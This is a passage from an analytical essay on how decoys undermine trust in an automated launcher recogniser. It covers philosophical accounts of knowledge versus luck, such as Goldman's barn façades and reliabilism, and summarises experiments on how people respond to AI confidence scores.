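None of these balloons needs to look like a warhead. To build exact replicas, the attacker must copy every feature the defence can measure, while a balloon around the real warhead hides most of those features at little cost. Sessler and colleagues add that a defence facing hundreds of objects may quickly discard those that look nothing like a warhead, and so discard the warhead too. In their example, an attacker sends two warheads and 500 decoys against 250 interceptors. If the defence can't tell them apart and fires every interceptor, it has just under a 50% chance of hitting each warhead and under a 25% chance of hitting both, even if no interceptor misses. The study relies on published physics, not trials of such balloons, so it shows that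 the method is feasible in principle but not that a new missile power would get it right the first time.

A launcher crew could do the same with plywood. Suppose the recogniser's makers add a "plywood decoy" class that catches nine in ten of these decoys, and analysts stop opening the pictures it flags. If the crew then nails plywood over its real launchers, the recogniser discards nine in ten of those too. With ten decoys per launcher, one in 11 discarded vehicles is a launcher, the same share as among all the vehicles. Once the crew copies the decoys' crude appearance, that appearance has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an analyst who relies on it alone can't tell decoys from launchers.

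### The barn and the façades

An analyst who trusts a flag on a real launcher in a field of decoys has a true belief, but partly by luck. Alvin Goldman published an example of this kind of luck in 1976, and Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies it to classifiers. A driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly thinks it is a barn. Goldman concludes that the driver doesn't know it is a barn, because he would have thought the same about any of the fakes. In ordinary countryside, the same glance would have given him knowledge.

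Goldman also proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Several philosophers have extended this to computers. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies it to simulations, using the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likelier that the next one will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that users can likewise be justified in believing a machine learning algorithm's results without seeing how it works, if there are good indicators of reliability in how people specified, coded, used and maintained it.

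Vandenburgh thinks trust requires more than reliability. The program that always answers "truck" is usually right, but its answer doesn't depend on the vehicle in front of it. He compares this to a bus crash in a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. That company is the most likely to be responsible, but few people would hold it liable on that basis alone.

He therefore adds a safety condition. A belief is safe if it would also be true in similar situations where the person would hold it. When decoys surround a real launcher, the flag on the launcher fails this test, because the next vehicle with the same score could easily be a plywood decoy. Comparing pixels can't measure how similar two situations are. Vandenburgh imagines two identical X-rays, one from a sick patient and one planted by a hacker. The situations are very different, and in most hospitals the second is far-fetched.

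Visitors to a zoo know a zebra when they see one, even though somebody could paint a mule to look like one. In Vandenburgh's view, a classifier can likewise give its users knowledge if it withstands the attacks that are likely where they use it, and keeping adversaries away from the inputs can work as well as hardening the network. The launcher recogniser's users can't keep the adversary away, because the adversary owns the trucks.

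Some philosophers object to this way of dividing knowledge from luck. They think the driver does know he is looking at a barn. His eyes work, the barn is real and it causes his belief in the normal way, so fakes he never looked at shouldn't matter.

Another objection is that the same flag can come from a reliable process or an unreliable one, depending on which population we count. Suppose a country has 1,000 launchers, 5,000 trucks and 100 decoys, and one district contains all the decoys, ten of the launchers and 50 of the trucks. About 90% of flags are correct in the whole country, but only 16% are correct in the district. The district figure is clearly more useful to an analyst, but the analyst can use it only after learning that the decoys are there.

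Reliabilists can also reply that they don't need the extra condition, because their theory already concerns reliability where people use the algorithm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also assumes this when it describes reliability as a defeasible reason to rely on an output, meaning one that further information can overturn. On the reliabilists' view, the recogniser is unreliable among decoys.

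An analyst may not need knowledge to decide whether to keep investigating or to act, although Vandenburgh draws on the view that we should stop investigating, or act, only on what we know. As in Chow's rule, the analyst can make both decisions from the probability of a launcher and how bad a mistake would be. A 16% chance of a launcher is ample reason to spend a minute on a picture, and even 95% may be too little to justify firing a missile.

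### How people respond to a displayed score

People who see a confidence score don't do these sums, but they can learn from experience how far to trust the score. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw an AI's choice of the colour with the most dots and its confidence in that choice, and judged whether the choice was right. They were told the answer immediately afterwards. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half of the time, and someone who used its scores perfectly would have judged its choice correctly in 97% of trials.

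The researchers assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| Version of the AI | Best rule | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Trust it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Trust it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Trust it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | Trust it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

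People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed version was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. According to the researchers' model, these people ended up ignoring the score instead of reading it backwards.

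Crews can create the reversed case by hiding their launchers under netting, so they score low, and building decoys that score high. The participants learned the truth after every trial and the rule never changed, advantages that an image analyst may lack. Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct for miscalibration, designers may not need to put calibration ahead of other goals. Their suggestion is reasonable for a weather app but much less so for satellite pictures.

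People also underuse good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation as well. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so copying it every time would have raised their accuracy by about 39 points, roughly three times the actual gain. Their confidence in their own answers rose even when their accuracy didn't. The experiment gave people the AI's overall accuracy, not a score for each answer.

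*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that a displayed score can also shift people's confidence in their own judgement towards the AI's. Participants whose own confidence was worse calibrated tended to reach less accurate joint decisions, with a correlation of −0.22 when the AI acted as an adviser and −0.43 when it acted as an equal partner. The first correlation is weak, and neither shows that poor calibration lowered the accuracy.

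This matters when an analyst, rather than a second sensor, checks the recogniser's flags. Suppose an analyst who hasn't seen the score confirms 90% of flagged launchers and 10% of flagged decoys and ordinary trucks, the same rates as the heat sensor. Then 63% of the confirmed flags are right. If seeing "launcher, 0.95" first makes the analyst confirm 95% of the launchers and 50% of the decoys and trucks, that share falls to 26%. None of these experiments used decoys, so the 50% is a guess, but an operator could measure it by showing the same pictures to some analysts with the score and to others without it.
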